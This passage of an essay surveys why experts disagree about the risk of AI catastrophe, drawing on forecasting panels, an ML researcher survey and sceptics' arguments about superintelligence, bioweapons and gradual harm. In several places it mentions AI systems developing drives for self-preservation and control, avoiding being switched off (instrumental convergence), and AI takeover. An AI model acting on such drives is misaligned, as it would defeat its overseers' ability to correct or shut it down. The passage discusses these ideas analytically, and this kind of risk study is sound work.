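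In the following round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability for each scenario that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

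| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress therefore makes the risk by 2100 five times as high. The 2023 estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups differed by a factor of 167, which is more than three successive fivefold increases (a factor of 125). Taken at face value, these figures imply that beliefs about the pace of progress would explain less than a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

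The comparison is rough. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far less extreme than an existential catastrophe. Also, the same panel gave both of its figures under different assumptions, while the 2023 figures come from two small groups chosen because they disagreed.

Most importantly, the two scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, not in whether superintelligence ever arrives. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100 probably still considers it likely if progress is slow until 2030. The 2% therefore includes the risk from advanced AI built after 2030. If the institute had asked experts to assume that nobody builds superintelligence this century, they might have given much less than 2%, which would have made the factor larger than five.

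The factor also includes some effects that don't depend on how capable AI eventually becomes. Experts wrote that faster progress raises the risk because laws and institutions have less time to adapt. Someone could accept the higher figure for that reason alone, without believing that AI would far surpass the most capable people.

The 2022 tournament is a fairer comparison because it used the same definition of catastrophe. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and its superforecasters at 2.13%, close to the panel's 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. If the experts were imagining rapid progress and the superforecasters slow progress, the pace of progress could account for nearly the whole difference. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since different people answered four years apart. But doubt about capability could plausibly explain a sixfold disagreement about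 catastrophe, even though it is a poor explanation for a 167-fold disagreement about existential catastrophe. If superforecasters who now expect AGI by about 2047 still put the chance of catastrophe near 2%, slower timelines cannot be the reason for their low estimates.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%. Experts have to suppose in this scenario that AI equals or beats the best people at everything within four years, which removes most of the usual doubts about capability. Beliefs about what AI systems will want and how people will respond account for the remaining factor of ten between 10% and certainty.

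### Where doubt about AI's abilities matters most

Some people's low estimates do rest entirely on doubt that superintelligence can be built. In September 2026, after an Anthropic engineer resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) called such statements "stunning". In a follow-up, he denied that the company can build superintelligence. He also dismissed the idea that language models will work out the missing steps themselves, describing it as a notion that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

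Newport's argument rests only on the claim that superintelligence is many innovations away, not on any view about the goals of AI systems or whether people could control them. This makes it more vulnerable to new evidence than the estimates of the 2023 sceptics. If AI-led research continued to speed up and Newport came to think superintelligence was likely within twenty years, his argument would give no other reason to think the risk is low. A sceptic who already expects powerful AI by 2100 but thinks people could control it would have much less reason to change their estimate.

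Some people who doubt today's AI methods have other reasons for their low estimates. LeCun puts the risk of existential catastrophe at effectively zero, but he also thinks that other methods could reach human-level AI within about a decade, so his doubts about today's methods can't explain so low an estimate. His reason is that he believes engineers will be able to design AI systems with safe objectives and built-in limits.

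Many researchers hold several of these beliefs at once. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which is close to superintelligence in those fields.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
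|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
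| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to protect itself and wanted more work on safety. The belief that AGI is too far away was strongly correlated with other answers, so doubt about capability and confidence in control often go together. Field did not ask for separate probabilities, so nobody can tell from this survey which belief lowers a respondent's estimate more.

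Doubt about AGI does not always make people indifferent to the danger. Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents must have thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those people presumably had another danger in mind, or thought a distant danger still deserved some researchers' attention.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Some experts may be unconcerned because they have never met the arguments. But it is equally plausible that people who are already worried choose to read about safety, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship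 on the subject. The sceptics of 2023 are better evidence of whether unfamiliarity explains low estimates, because they spent weeks studying the arguments, could summarise them well and hardly changed their estimates.

### Danger without superintelligence

A low probability of superintelligence implies a low total risk only if less capable AI is nearly harmless, which Newport does not believe. As an example of the harm to expect, he cites a series of attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions from many AI agents and released them with poor safeguards because it wanted to do well on a hacking test. The agents used technology that millions of software developers use with few problems.

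The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and questions whether people should be debating self-improving AI at all. Almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it, a focus he is increasingly sceptical of. He worries most about biology, and in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026) he calls protection against AI-designed diseases the most pressing issue facing humanity. His co-author, Ramez Naam, is the same futurist who doubts that AI's self-improvement can sustain itself.

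Smith reasons that natural viruses and bacteria harm people only as a by-product of their own survival and reproduction, but that a person could use AI to help design one to kill. Nobody can patch the human body the way programmers patch software, so defence has to start with stopping people from making such weapons. Such an attack requires an AI that is very good at one branch of biology and a person who wants to misuse it, but not an AI with goals of its own or abilities that exceed people's in every field.

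Many biologists disagree with him. Some argue that people greatly overestimate how easily AI could design dangerous viruses, and that the benefits for medicine will be much larger. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, replies that a scientist's failure to see a way to do it doesn't show that nobody could. Any one design would probably fail, as most projects in biology do, but someone might try many. Smith and Naam add that experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress in their own fields. In one set of forecasts, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2034. AI had already done so by April 2025. Building a working weapon takes more than the knowledge tested, and the practical difficulties may be much harder to overcome, but forecasts that were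 off by five to nine years are a poor reason to feel reassured.

Unreliable AI can also cause harm gradually. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that a sudden takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents can do far more than they can do reliably. He contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which spent over a decade learning to drive before opening to the public, at first within carefully chosen areas. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He thinks most ways of making AI agents equally reliable will involve rebuilding human work around them, much as Waymo first limited its cars to easy streets. He is more worried about this rebuilding than about a rebellion, so the unreliability that lowers his estimate of a takeover also raises his estimate of gradual harm.

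LEAP's forecasts support the view that AI could cause serious harm without superintelligence. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, both groups of forecasters see an even chance of it coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The superforecasters considered this kind of disaster more likely than the experts did, so they are not playing down AI's dangers in general.

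The panel also expected damage without any single disaster. The median expert forecast that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The panel also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Whether that could lead to an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify if the definition includes a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but it would not meet the definition Rosenberg and colleagues used unless the economy or population also collapsed.

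These forecasts refute the claim that there is no serious risk without superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk to civilisation. An event that kills a tenth of humanity kills about 16 million times as many people as one that kills 50. The same panel gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, but gave a catastrophe only a 1% chance by then if progress was slow until 2030.

A small risk of catastrophe from ordinary AI can still dominate a sceptic's total. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 1% chance by 2100, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose also that the chance of an AI catastrophe without superintelligence is 1%. That is half the panel's figure for slow progress, since part of the panel's 2% may come from superintelligence that arrives later. The total is then

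0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.5%,

and two-thirds of it does not involve superintelligence. Even complete certainty that superintelligence will never exist would lower this person's estimate only to 1%. For extinction, the second term would be much smaller, because a disease or a war is far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone.

### What a 1% credence implies for action

Many of the 2023 sceptics did not think their low estimates meant that AI was safe. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

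Arithmetic supports the first of these views. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, averaged over all the ways the future might go. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, that is about 1.1 million a year, nearly as many as die on the world's roads. The sceptics' median of 0.12% comes to about 130,000 a year. These figures leave out people who would never be born and any harm short of death.

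The size of the risk from AI affects how much people should give up to reduce it, even if it does not affect whether they should act at all. Testing new models for dangerous abilities requires little sacrifice and may be worthwhile whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 25%. Halting AI research for decades would sacrifice most of the technology's benefits, including medical ones, and could be justified at 25% but not at 1%.

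It also matters whether the 1% is the chance of superintelligence or of extinction. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence arriving within the next five years below 1%, let alone within ten, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. It concludes that these two claims justify urgent research and precautions. But someone who accepts a 1% chance of superintelligence and a one-in-ten chance that it would be fatal should put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths. That is still a lot to prevent, but the case for expensive measures is ten times weaker than it would be with a 1% risk of extinction.

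One reader of the essay thought even 1% was too high. The reader argued that superintelligence can first arrive in only one decade, so the chance for any particular decade should start far below 1%, and that today's language models are not evidence for a higher figure if they lack something essential. People were already excited about thinking machines in the 1840s, the reader pointed out, when Charles Babbage was designing his Analytical Engine, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was not ready until 1945.

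The essay's author replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress, when many experts take the possibility seriously, than in one picked at random. The 1840s were also comparatively promising, and someone living then could have given rapid progress a small but real chance while being 99% sure that it would soon run into obstacles. Another participant calculated that a 25% chance of AGI within a century, divided equally, gives 2.5% for each decade. Even a fifth of that for the coming decade is 0.5%, which the participant thought was worth worrying about. To get far below 0.5%, a sceptic has to be almost certain that current progress is irrelevant, although other experts who know the same facts disagree.

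The same reader had two objections that would apply even if the risk were 1%. One was that the risk may not be neglected, because AI companies, universities and governments already work on it. The other was that research may not reduce it, because nobody can make a technology safe before knowing what it will look like. These objections are better than the reader's earlier one, because the value of acting depends on how much it lowers the risk. Work on the wrong kind of AI would prevent no deaths, whereas work that cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would prevent 8 million in expectation.

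That uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that are useful whichever kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. Better monitoring for new diseases, secure computer systems and rules for testing AI agents would reduce the smaller disasters that LEAP's forecasters consider likely, and some of them would also help against more capable systems. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, also wants outside intervention to make AI companies follow ordinary safety procedures and concentrate on useful products, because he doesn't expect them to reform on their own. Governments may act regardless of how this debate ends. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
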